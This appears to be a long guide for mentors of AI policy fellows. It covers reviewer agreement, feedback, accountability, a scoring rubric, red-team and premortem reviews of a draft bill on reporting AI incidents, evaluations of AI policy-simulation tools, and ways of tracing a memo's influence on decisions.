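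But both studies measured how closely the trainees agreed with the experts. A mentee whose predictions improve over a fellowship has learned how the mentor thinks, which is valuable if the mentor is right. If the mentor wrongly believes that companies always comply with the letter of a statute, a good student will learn that belief too. Fire commanders see whether the fire goes out, but few mentors have had such feedback on the effects of laws, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, mentors' intuitions about those effects deserve less trust.

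### What officials can judge

Officials are the best judges of whether advice is usable, will arrive in time, and is addressed to someone with the power to follow it. The decision record, for example, contains a request for the chair to introduce a bill by 1 March 2027. A legislative aide might know things that a mentor with ten years' experience of AI governance may not: that the senate's deadline for new bills is 12 February, that the agency in the memo has no power to demand reports, and that the chair has promised not to sponsor anything expensive this year.

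In February 2026, the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, launched a competition in which people new to policy work could get this kind of judgement. Its forecasters supplied five forecasts, with reasons, about events in the next 18 to 24 months, on subjects including autonomous weapons, AI's effects on British finance and IT jobs, and a possible collapse of the AI market. In its original call, the Swift Centre asked entrants to choose one forecast and advise a British secretary of state, setting out up to three options with their risks and costs and recommending one. Entrants used a four-page template modelled on the advice that political leaders normally get. Judges with experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy graded the 29 entries.

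The design partly separates forecasting from recommending what to do, two skills that a memo usually mixes. Entrants could disagree with the forecasts, but they all started from the same ones, so the judges could concentrate on what each person recommended. A mentor could copy this by giving five mentees the same forecast, decision-maker and four-page limit.

The competition's organiser thinks most AI safety work is of little use to an official who has fifteen minutes for a brief and must advise a minister within two days. The organiser describes eight stages in a government decision, and argues that most of this work serves the first two, identifying an issue and drawing attention to it. The organiser says it works very well to skip to the sixth stage, where officials write options and a recommendation, or even to the eighth, where they draft the law. This is one practitioner's experience,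 and the competition did not test it. The announcement of the results names several notable entries but gives no grading criteria, so an entrant can't easily work out what to do better next time.

Officials also have limits as judges. The aide is an authority on what the chair can do by February, but can't tell any better than the mentor whether near-miss reports would prevent harm. A career in government doesn't prevent overconfidence either, as Friedman's security officials showed. And an official who calls a proposal unrealistic usually means it is unrealistic this year. Committee staff may need that same proposal in the weeks after a serious accident.

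It makes sense to ask officials early about the things they know best. In one of Banerjee's projects, the fellow interviews current and former government staff in oversight roles before proposing any reforms. The mentee could ask the aide which people would have to sign off on the bill, what else is competing for the chair's time, and which paragraph of the memo the aide would cut.

### How often two readers agree

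Two mentors might give the same memo different scores. Research funders have good data on this kind of disagreement because they ask several people to score the same application independently. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. The funders' averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually want.

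A single reviewer is less reliable than that. Earlier studies, which Hesselberg and colleagues collect, put the figure for one reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With *r* = 0.26, the figure from Austria's national science fund, two reviewers together reach only 0.41, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. Across the whole range of earlier studies, it would take between 6 and 15. The same figure has a more intuitive meaning. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two reviewers agree on which of two applications is better is

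$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.26)}{\pi} \approx 58\%,$$

which is not much better than tossing a coin. A mentee who gets a 5 from one mentor and an 8 from another has not necessarily found a harsh mentor and a kind one. In the Norwegian data, only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers. Nor does expertise seem to help. Reviewers whom the funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

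*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found better agreement among reviewers for another funder. It covered 24,897 European research proposals, each scored by three reviewers, and a typical proposal's scores differed from their average by only 5.4 points out of 100. This doesn't contradict the Norwegian result, because the two studies measure different things. If nearly all proposals deserve between 80 and 90, reviewers can be within five points of each other and still rank the proposals in completely different orders. That level of agreement may be enough for a mentor who wants to know whether a draft is acceptable, but it is not enough for picking the best of five drafts.

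Readers may agree more about bad work than about good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, a study of grant reviewers, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application met a hypothetical funding cut-off for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Some of this gap would arise by chance. If reviewers passed one application in five at random, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first's rejections but only 20% of their passes. The study is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are better at seeing faults than merits, but it still gives a mentee a reason not to rely on one reader's enthusiasm.

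Even a high score from a review panel may predict little about how productive a project will be. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded American medical grants with percentile scores of 20 or better and found that the scores hardly distinguished the more productive grants from the less productive. These were all strong applications, so the scores might predict better across a wider range, but a mentor comparing final drafts from a selective fellowship also judges work within a narrow range of quality.

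Unlike grant reviewers, mentors discuss a memo with its author for weeks and can ask what an unclear sentence means, which may help them agree. But grant reviewers usually have written criteria, while many mentors have only a general sense of what a good memo looks like.

### When feedback holds a mentee back

Feedback can also make people worse at a task. In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance. On average, feedback improved performance by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. A mentor who tells a mentee "you don't think like a policy person yet" risks doing this. It is safer and more useful to point out that the second paragraph of their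 draft doesn't name anyone who would enforce the rule.

Even good comments can cause problems later. Klein and Baxter (2006) argue in *Cognitive Transformation Theory* that people who get rapid feedback from an instructor improve faster during training but may be less able to use the skill afterwards. Because someone else points out their mistakes, they don't need to look for signs of them and don't learn how. This is a serious problem for a mentee, who will lose the mentor after three months and go to work in a field where there is very little feedback.

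Klein and Baxter also say that people need a reasonably good understanding of a subject to make sense of feedback, but need feedback to get that understanding. For instance, a mentee who believes that a law works if its wording is strict enough may hear "the agency has no staff" as a request for another sentence about budgets, when the mentor meant that the whole theory was wrong. Repeating the comment won't help much. The mentor has to find out what the mentee believes about how laws take effect, and then show them a strictly worded law that achieved nothing.

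The argument for the claim about supplied feedback is stronger than the evidence. Klein and Baxter rely on a study of movement skills by Schmidt and Wulf, though their own paper is about how thinking skills differ from physical ones. Still, a mentor can guard against the problem with almost no extra effort. In the first month, the mentor comments on everything. In the second, the mentee attaches a list of the draft's three worst weaknesses, and the mentor comments only on what the list leaves out. In the third, the mentee also has to find some evidence on their own, such as a recording of a hearing on a similar bill or an aide's answer to a question about it.

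### Holding people to process or to outcomes

A mentor assessing a mentee has to choose what to hold them responsible for. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for American intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Analysts can be held responsible for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

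There is a strong case for judging process rather than outcomes when luck matters a lot. Analysts may become timid if they expect to be punished for events that nobody could have foreseen. People also find ways to improve their numbers without improving their work. At the food company Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services. A mentee whose forecasts count towards a reference could similarly improve their record by choosing easy questions.

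Supporters of outcome accountability reply that under process accountability, analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous, and reviewers who share an outlook may approve each other's mistakes. They add that judging outcomes protects dissenters. Someone whose colleagues all think their method is poor may have an excellent record, but can't use it in their defence under a pure process system.

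Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two systems over ten months of the Good Judgment Project. They gave 1,850 forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to answer for process, outcomes or both. Half of the process score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. The researchers also measured how often someone who read an explanation then changed their own forecast. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, the results were:

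| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcomes | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |

All three groups learned how their questions had turned out, so a lack of that information does not explain why the process group did worse. The difference was about 0.018 for individuals, smaller than for the groups' averages, and it appeared mainly on questions from later in the season. A different way of scoring process might have done better.

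Forecasters who had to justify themselves wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their minds gained no more accuracy from them than from the other groups' explanations (last column). This should worry mentors, because a mentee who works hard to satisfy a mentor may likewise become more convincing to that mentor faster than they become more accurate.

A fellowship should judge only some work by outcomes. Forecasters in Chang and colleagues' study could answer up to 137 questions, about three of which resolved each month. Mentees can get nearly as much feedback by forecasting hearing dates and filing deadlines, and the mentor should judge those forecasts by their scores. Recommendations provide far less feedback, so the mentor has to judge the process behind them and accept that this judgement may be wrong.

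### A rubric that two mentors can score

Tetlock and Mellers list eight standards that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2007, and five of them suit a policy memo with little change. They cover the quality of sources, uncertainty, the separation of evidence from assumptions, alternatives, and logic. A sixth, relevance to national security, can become usability for the memo's reader. Consistency over time matters less in a first memo, and accuracy has to wait for the forecasts in the decision record. That leaves six questions, which mentors can answer by reading the memo and the decision record together:

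| Question | Score 0 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader see how good the evidence is? | Important claims have no source | Each important claim has a source and a comment on its quality |
| Is the uncertainty clear? | "Will" and "may" throughout | A probability and a date for each claim on which the advice depends |
| Are the assumptions visible? | The author mixes them with the facts | The author labels them and names the one that would sink the advice if false |
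| Does the author consider alternatives? | Only the recommended option appears | The author gives the best case for doing nothing and for one serious rival |
| Does the advice follow? | It would be the same if the main findings were reversed | The author shows which findings would change it |
| Can the reader use it? | No named decision-maker, or one without the power to act | A named person can take the action by the stated date |

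A draft that falls in between gets a 1. The mentors score it separately and, for each score, write a sentence pointing to a passage in the draft. An official, if one is available, scores the last question. The mentors then discuss any question on which they are two points apart, but they keep their original scores, because agreement after a discussion may only mean that the more senior mentor won. Adding up the scores is a bad idea because a memo with full marks on five questions and a zero for usability would get 10 out of 12, even though the chair couldn't use it.

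After ten drafts, the mentors can check whether they are applying the rubric in the same way. Suppose they gave identical scores on 32 of the 50 occasions when both answered one of the first five questions, which is 64%. If each of them gave a 0 on 20% of occasions, a 1 on 50% and a 2 on 30%, they would agree 38% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

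$$\kappa = \frac{0.64-0.38}{1-0.38} \approx 0.42,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The mentors should look for the question that causes most of the disagreement and rewrite its descriptions. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to improve agreement only a little, so a kappa of 0.42 may not rise very far.

Mentors can also agree because they share a bias. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, suspect that supervisors give kinder process ratings to analysts whose conclusions they like. To check for this, each mentor can write down whether they support a draft's recommendation before scoring it. If the drafts they support keep getting higher marks for sources and logic, either good reasoning leads people to the mentors' opinions or the mentors are favoring drafts they agree with. A second scorer who opposes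 the recommendation would help to distinguish the two.

Tetlock and Mellers also propose testing whether supervisors' ratings of process predict later accuracy. A fellowship could do this on a small scale by having mentors score the written reasons for each mentee's short-term forecasts on the first three questions, then comparing those scores with the mentees' Brier scores. With 50 mentees, a correlation would need to be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the fellowship might need to pool several years of results. Even a clear correlation would only show that the mentors can recognise good reasoning about short-term events.

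## Red-team review and simulation of a draft

People often keep their doubts about a plan to themselves. McDermott (2023) recalls a workshop where the psychologist Gary Klein showed the audience the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away, and the silence turned out to be part of Klein's lesson. A mentee's colleagues can easily stay silent about their doubts when the mentor already likes a memo. A red-team review makes it the reviewers' job to find the strongest reasons why the draft is wrong or would fail, so they can do it without seeming rude.

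### How to run the review

The best time for a red-team review is when the draft is complete but the mentee still has weeks to change it, perhaps the seventh or eighth week of a twelve-week fellowship. If the review happens earlier, reviewers will criticize gaps that the mentee was going to fill anyway. If it happens in the last week, the mentee won't have time to write a different recommendation and will be tempted to answer every objection with a footnote.

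Five reviewers can take one question each. None of them should have helped with the draft, so the mentor can chair the meeting but not review. At least one reviewer should sincerely disagree with the recommendation. Another should know the people the policy would regulate, for example a lawyer who has advised technology companies on reporting rules.

A few days before the meeting, the reviewers get the memo, its main sources and the claims from the decision record on which the advice depends. The mentee removes the probabilities, because people tend to stay close to a number they have seen. The questions for the incident-reporting memo might be these:

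| Question | The reviewer's task |
|---|---|
| False premise | Pick the claim that would sink the advice if it were false, and find the best evidence against it. |
| Political failure | The bill died in 2027. Explain who killed it and at what stage. |
| Evasion | A developer's lawyer wants to report as little as the wording allows. Write the lawyer's advice. |
| Harmful side effects | The law works as written and somebody is worse off. Explain who, and how. |
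| A better alternative | Find something the same chair could do with the same effort that would do more good. |

The reviewers first spend about 45 minutes writing objections alone, giving each one a probability of being right. Then they meet for an hour and take turns reading out one objection at a time. The mentee may ask what an objection means but may not answer it yet, because a quick defence tends to end the discussion.

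Afterwards the mentee logs every objection, the evidence for it, a reply and one of four decisions: change the advice, change the wording, keep the draft because the reply is sufficient, or accept the risk. The mentee needs the last option because reviewers can make a plan worse. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend a form of red-team exercise for American national security strategy, warn that participants may weaken a plan in a futile effort to remove all its risks. They also worry about leaks, so they work in a small trusted group and keep no written record. A mentee needs a record to learn from, but should not send it to the chair's office, where an opponent might obtain it through a public records request.

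As the author, the mentee decides what to change. To keep the mentee from dismissing inconvenient objections, each reviewer notes in the log whether the mentee's reply answers their objection. If a reviewer still thinks an objection is fatal, the mentor decides whether the memo can go out, and the memo must include the disagreement so that the chair knows about it.

### Two objections to the incident-reporting memo

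The memo asks for a bill that makes developers report break-ins and escapes by their models within fifteen days, even if nobody is hurt. A former company lawyer, who is reviewing the draft for ways developers could evade the bill, notices that it doesn't say when the fifteen days begin. Most readers would assume they begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under that reading, the easiest way to comply is to avoid discovering incidents, by keeping fewer logs and not investigating when an agent turns up somewhere unexpected. The lawyer thinks it 70% likely that at least one large developer would do this.

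This objection changes the advice. In the decision record, the mentee had already committed to rewriting the clause if the committee's staff warned that companies would investigate less, and the same warning from a company lawyer is about as good a reason. In the new version, the fifteen days begin when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. Developers also have to keep logs of their agents' activity for a year, and the state may not penalise a company based only on the company's own early report. Companies will probably fight the logging duty, so the mentee has to reconsider the forecast that the governor will sign the bill.

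The reviewer looking for side effects objects that reports of break-ins would teach criminals which methods work. The mentee answers that the bill, like the laws in California and New York, would exempt individual reports from public records requests, and that the state would publish lessons only after the developer had fixed the weakness. The reviewer accepts this but had missed it because it was on the memo's fourth page. The chair's staff could miss it too, so the mentee moves it to the first page and leaves the advice unchanged.

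Argument can't settle every objection. If a reviewer says that industry will defeat a bill, the reviewer and the writer can turn this into a forecast, such as whether a trade association will testify against the bill by 31 May 2027, and each write down a probability. This is one of the few ways to find out later whether the red team was right.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The political question in the table uses the premortem, a technique described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed. Team members write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out of politeness, and then take turns reading them aloud.

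Klein supported the technique by claiming that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that in the experiment Klein cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989, people who treated the event as certain produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

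Most later experiments measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 students assessed an H1N1 flu lockdown plan in one of five ways. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Confidence in the premortem group also recovered the most once the students had thought of solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) similarly found that 53 students lost more confidence in a cybersecurity plan after imagining its failure than after imagining its success or doing an unrelated task. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and neither result shows that they were.

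Keysor and colleagues also compared group premortems with solo ones and found no significant difference in confidence. With 43 students, they could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 0.85 of a standard deviation. Still, a mentee who can't gather five people has no strong reason to skip the premortem.

An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff in 2016 is more useful because it measured the quality of the objections. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. They had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, taken from a real case, to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at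 spotting rare disasters that people had missed in the real case. But 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams, so a few unusually good ones could have affected the result a lot.

Teams may not fix the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons they listed, yet surprisingly few teams made their games simpler.

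*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a similar problem from four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did not affect whether people then acted to improve their results. A mentee doing a premortem could likewise write that the bill failed because Congress acted first, and feel that they could have done nothing about it. It helps to require the mentee to add to each reason in the log something they could have done differently, such as giving the chair a version of the bill that would survive a federal law.

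More encouraging evidence comes from 52 Army cadets who worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military check of the plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and took no longer. But the cadets could act on a problem within minutes, while the mentee has to persuade a chair, a committee and a governor.

### Appointed critics and genuine ones

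A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans. The table's first question, about false premises, resembles devil's advocacy, and the last is a small dialectical inquiry.

Summaries of the research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry differ. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier studies found both methods improve a group's performance compared with simply relying on experts. Schwenk, who compared the two methods with expert advice on a company's strategy in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), describes the earlier results as conflicting, and Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research on devil's advocates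 mixed. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, and found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

Other research has examined whether a critic must sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's arguments were scripted. Two of them agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups a third person argued for a high sum, either as a seemingly sincere critic or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The critic made the same arguments in both versions, so only their apparent sincerity differed. Participants who faced the devil's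 advocate tended to think of more support for their original view, while the seemingly sincere critic led them to consider other views.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it matters if participants know what a devil's advocate really believes. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who privately agreed with the assigned position and one who privately disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people proposed. An interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. It adds that a single dissenter can free other people to disagree with the majority even when the dissenter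 is wrong.

The two lines of research are compatible because they make different comparisons. An appointed critic is probably better than none, and a critic who really disagrees is better still. For the incident-reporting memo, the mentee could look for a colleague who thinks states should leave AI to Congress. If nobody in the fellowship disagrees with the advice, the mentee can let the reviewers choose which of the five questions to take, so that they at least pursue doubts they really have.

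Intelligence analysts use another technique, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The aim is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

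Analysis of competing hypotheses suits only part of a red-team review, because often nobody has thought of the right objection to a memo. It can help with interpreting evidence. Suppose California's first annual report counts only two incidents. There may have been few incidents, the legal threshold may be too high, or companies may not be looking. The low count fits all three explanations, so the mentee can't use it to choose between them. News of several unreported break-ins would count against the first. In 2019 Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. The analysts who used it did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. A mentee can still use the technique's grid of evidence and explanations to find evidence that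 fits every explanation, but has little reason to trust a total of the marks.

### How long a critic would need

A mentee could go on answering objections indefinitely, so it helps to have some standard for when a draft is good enough. Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, asks how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is significantly off in a particular direction, or much less robust than the author claims. He distinguishes three versions:

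- **A-hardness** is the minimum number of hours that anyone in the world would need.
- **B-hardness** is the minimum for anyone who is not especially hard to reach, including people who know the subject well.
- **C-hardness** is the minimum for a reasonably smart critic who knows little about the subject and works alone.

He gives GiveWell as an example. As he remembers it, GiveWell became much better at keeping its donors once its staff could answer donors' questions satisfactorily for an hour. He estimates that its C-hardness was then at least ten hours, and guesses that its A-hardness has since passed 100 hours.

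The chair's staff may spend an hour on the mentee's memo, while a trade association could pay a specialist to attack it for a week. The memo therefore needs to withstand well over an hour of scrutiny before it goes to the staff, and perhaps forty hours of a specialist's attack before the chair defends the bill in public.

A mentee can test C-hardness by giving a colleague from another field two hours to demolish the draft. If the colleague succeeds in forty minutes, the C-hardness is at most forty minutes. Failure is less informative, because the measure depends on the fastest critic. Suppose that the draft has a serious flaw which one in five such critics would find within two hours. The chance that three critics all miss it is

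$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%,$$

and even ten would miss it 11% of the time.

The measure also helps to decide which objections deserve more work. Karnofsky used to ask GiveWell's staff whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on a question or write a few sentences with their best guess and list the question for further investigation. The mentee can ask the same about each objection in the red team's log. The mentee needs to answer an objection now if a lobbyist could prove it in an afternoon, but can list it in the memo as an open question if proving it would take a month of interviews inside AI companies.

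### Why a draft that survives can still be wrong

Karnofsky's hours measure how hard it is to demonstrate an error, not whether there is one. "Policymakers should take near misses seriously" is almost impossible to prove wrong, but it doesn't tell the chair what to do. A precise claim can also be hard to refute for a bad reason, for example because only AI companies have the evidence against it.

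The effect on a draft's prospects is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 drafts are unsound. Reviewers could find the flaw in 25 of these from public documents. Only insiders know about the flaw in the other 25, for instance engineers who could explain that the logs a bill relies on don't exist. A perfect red team rejects the first 25 and passes all 50 sound drafts, so the share of surviving drafts that are unsound is

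$$\frac{25}{50+25} \approx 33\%.$$

If the team finds only 60% of the flaws it could find, 10 more unsound drafts survive and the unsound share of surviving drafts rises to 41%. That is still below the 50% before review. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the share below a third, but adding one of the engineers could.

Red teams also reject good advice. A reviewer can argue confidently that companies will evade a law when most would comply, and the mentee may drop a sound proposal without ever learning that the reviewer was wrong. Mentors should therefore not score a mentee by how many objections a memo attracts or survives.

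### Software that scores or simulates proposals

In 2026 several research teams published AI tools for analysing policy proposals. A mentee can use some of them in minutes, but the teams validated each one on a much narrower question than whether a policy works.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that measures what a policy text emphasises. The tool compares passages with written descriptions of 31 features, grouped under five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Incident reporting, including near misses, makes up 15% of the safety score. The researchers interviewed 24 experts to refine the descriptions and assembled 91 model policies. For 73 of the 91, the tool's highest score matched the category the researchers had assigned. This test is partly circular,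 because the same policies helped to shape the descriptions.

Carvão and colleagues also ran their tool on 883 other documents, spot-checked its classifications against an existing database's labels, and compared its scores with those of commercial language models. The tool scored the European Union's Digital Markets Act 50 out of 100 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave it 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy. Carvão and colleagues think the commercial models miss secondary aims, but acknowledge that their own method may push scores towards the middle. Nobody has an independent measure of the right answer.

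The researchers make clear that the scores do not measure effectiveness. The scores also don't show whether a provision is for or against a measure, so a bill that abolished incident reporting could score much like one that required it. A mentee could still use the tool to check a draft's emphasis. If a memo about near misses scores highest on national security, the chair's staff may misunderstand the memo's purpose.

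Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues try to find good combinations of policies in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). For political manipulation, one of the three harms they study, members of the public had suggested 31 actions, which can be combined in about two billion ways. The researchers prompt a language model to rewrite short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, then use a separate prompt to have a model rate how severe and widespread the harm is in the rewritten stories. A search algorithm keeps the combinations that do best on harm reduction, cost and the public's preferences.

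The researchers checked the model's ratings against those of 109 Americans, who read 18 stories. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how many people the harm affects and 0.62 for plausibility. With so few stories, the true correlation for severity could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model can predict how bad a story seems to ordinary readers, and Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm. When the model rewrites the story, it assumes what effect the policy would have on the harm.

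The results also depend heavily on the user's priorities. With equal weights on harm, cost and public preference, the search typically recommended one or two actions. When only harm counted, it recommended eleven on average. For media sensationalism, one harm-only set had twelve actions, and the expert panel judged four of them impossible, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. A mentee could use such a search to find ideas for the "better alternative" question, but not to rank them.

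*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with real events. It uses 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents to test whether language models can predict which proposals passed, whom they affected, and whether each affected group gained or lost. The main reference answers come from official records and from people who coded the documented effects.

Le and colleagues scored predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on proposals that passed and on those that failed, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that read a description of the bill scored 0.80, and adding the events that led up to the bill raised this to 0.89. But predicting from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86. When two models saw only the titles of American bills, which reduces the risk of giving away the outcome, they scored 0.55 and 0.51. The models may also have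 memorized some outcomes. Even one with an official training cutoff in September 2021 could recall four of six facts from 2023 or later, and a newer one recalled all six. A much better test will come after the current Congress ends, when the researchers plan to score 68 saved predictions about pending measures.

The models did better at judging who gains and who loses, though they were told which groups the policy affected. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best untrained approach, which asked a model to consider all the groups together, scored 0.77, compared with 0.39 for always giving the more common answer. More lifelike simulations were less accurate than this approach. Having the model play each group separately scored 0.65, and letting the simulated groups exchange messages for three rounds raised that only to 0.70.

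The results of simulated bargaining can also reflect the actors' instructions more than the politics being simulated. In a simulation of America's 2022 chip export controls, the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese member. When the researchers told them to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

A mentee would most like help with the evasion question, but the evidence there is weakest. In a separate test, the models had to predict which public actions each group took in response to a bill. The best score was about 0.25, against 0.12 for answering "comply" every time. The fifteen actions they could choose from included lobbying and litigation but not evasion. Le and colleagues also compared their benchmark's labels for eleven governance failures with the findings of official inquiries. The comparison tests whether the labels identify the right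 cause of each failure, but not whether a simulation would have predicted it.

For now, a mentee can run a simulation after the human reviewers have written their objections, to look for affected groups the reviewers missed. Each suggestion needs evidence, like any other objection in the log. If one suggestion is that the near-miss bill would burden university laboratories, for example, the mentee can check whether any of them trains models large enough to fall under the bill.

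## Finding out whether the work influenced a decision

After the memo goes to the chair's office, the first news from outside the fellowship is usually about uptake, meaning whether a decision-maker uses the work. An aide might call with a question, or a bill might appear with a clause that resembles one in the memo. This can happen within weeks, years before anyone knows what the law achieved. Uptake doesn't show whether the advice was good, since officials can adopt bad advice because it is cheap to carry out and ignore good advice because the legislative session is about to end.

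Britain's Climate Change Committee advises the government, and the government's responses to its advice are unusually well documented. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025) summarises a study of those responses between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23% of the 592 recommendations it answered, but only 2% of those accepted, or about three, in full. It was less likely to accept recommendations on cutting emissions if they included targets, such as a number or a deadline. It was more likely to accept advice on adapting to climate change if the committee had given that advice before, and less likely to reject it if it suited existing policies. The study did not rate how sound the advice was, so sound advice may also have been accepted more often. Still, a mentee who judged quality by acceptance might learn to leave out the dates and numbers that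 make advice checkable.

### Five traces, from weakest to strongest

Downloads and citations show that somebody found the work, but that person may be a student or a rival lobbyist. Overton, the largest database of citations in policy documents, also covers think tanks and charities (*Science cited in policy documents*, 2024), so a citation there may come from a friendly think tank and can be weaker evidence than it seems. Organisations also cite themselves. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI sent to American federal agencies and found self-citation among every type of commenter.

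Even when a regulator cites a piece of work, it may have rejected the work's advice. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

A meeting with an official is weak evidence that the work influenced a decision. The official may have agreed to spend half an hour out of courtesy, or to be able to say later that the office had consulted widely.

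**Requests for follow-up** are better evidence of influence, because the official has read enough to want more. If an aide asks how many developers a proposed near-miss clause would cover, someone is probably considering the clause. But the aide may be collecting arguments against it, or may have sent the same question to five other groups.

**Reused wording** is stronger evidence still, because it connects a particular document to a particular decision. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match public comments with provisions of American federal rules. Agencies took wording for the final rule directly from 11% of the comments matched to a modified provision and 26% of those matched to a newly added one. These rates don't apply to comments in general, because the matching had already picked out comments that resembled the rule. When people checked 70 of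 the labels for direct reuse, they confirmed 80%.

Similar wording can also come from a shared source. If the definition of a frontier model in both the memo and the bill comes from New York's law, the match is no evidence that the chair's staff read the memo.

Testimony from the people who made the decision is usually the strongest evidence of influence. The lawyer who drafted the clause may remember where it came from. But people can overstate the work's influence. Officials like to be kind to young researchers, and a politician may prefer to credit independent experts for something the party leadership wanted anyway. Understating influence is also common. An aide can pass on an idea from a memo without naming the memo, and the chair will then honestly deny having heard of it. The mentee should therefore ask at least two people separately how the bill came to cover near misses, before mentioning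 the memo to either of them.

### Tracing where a clause came from

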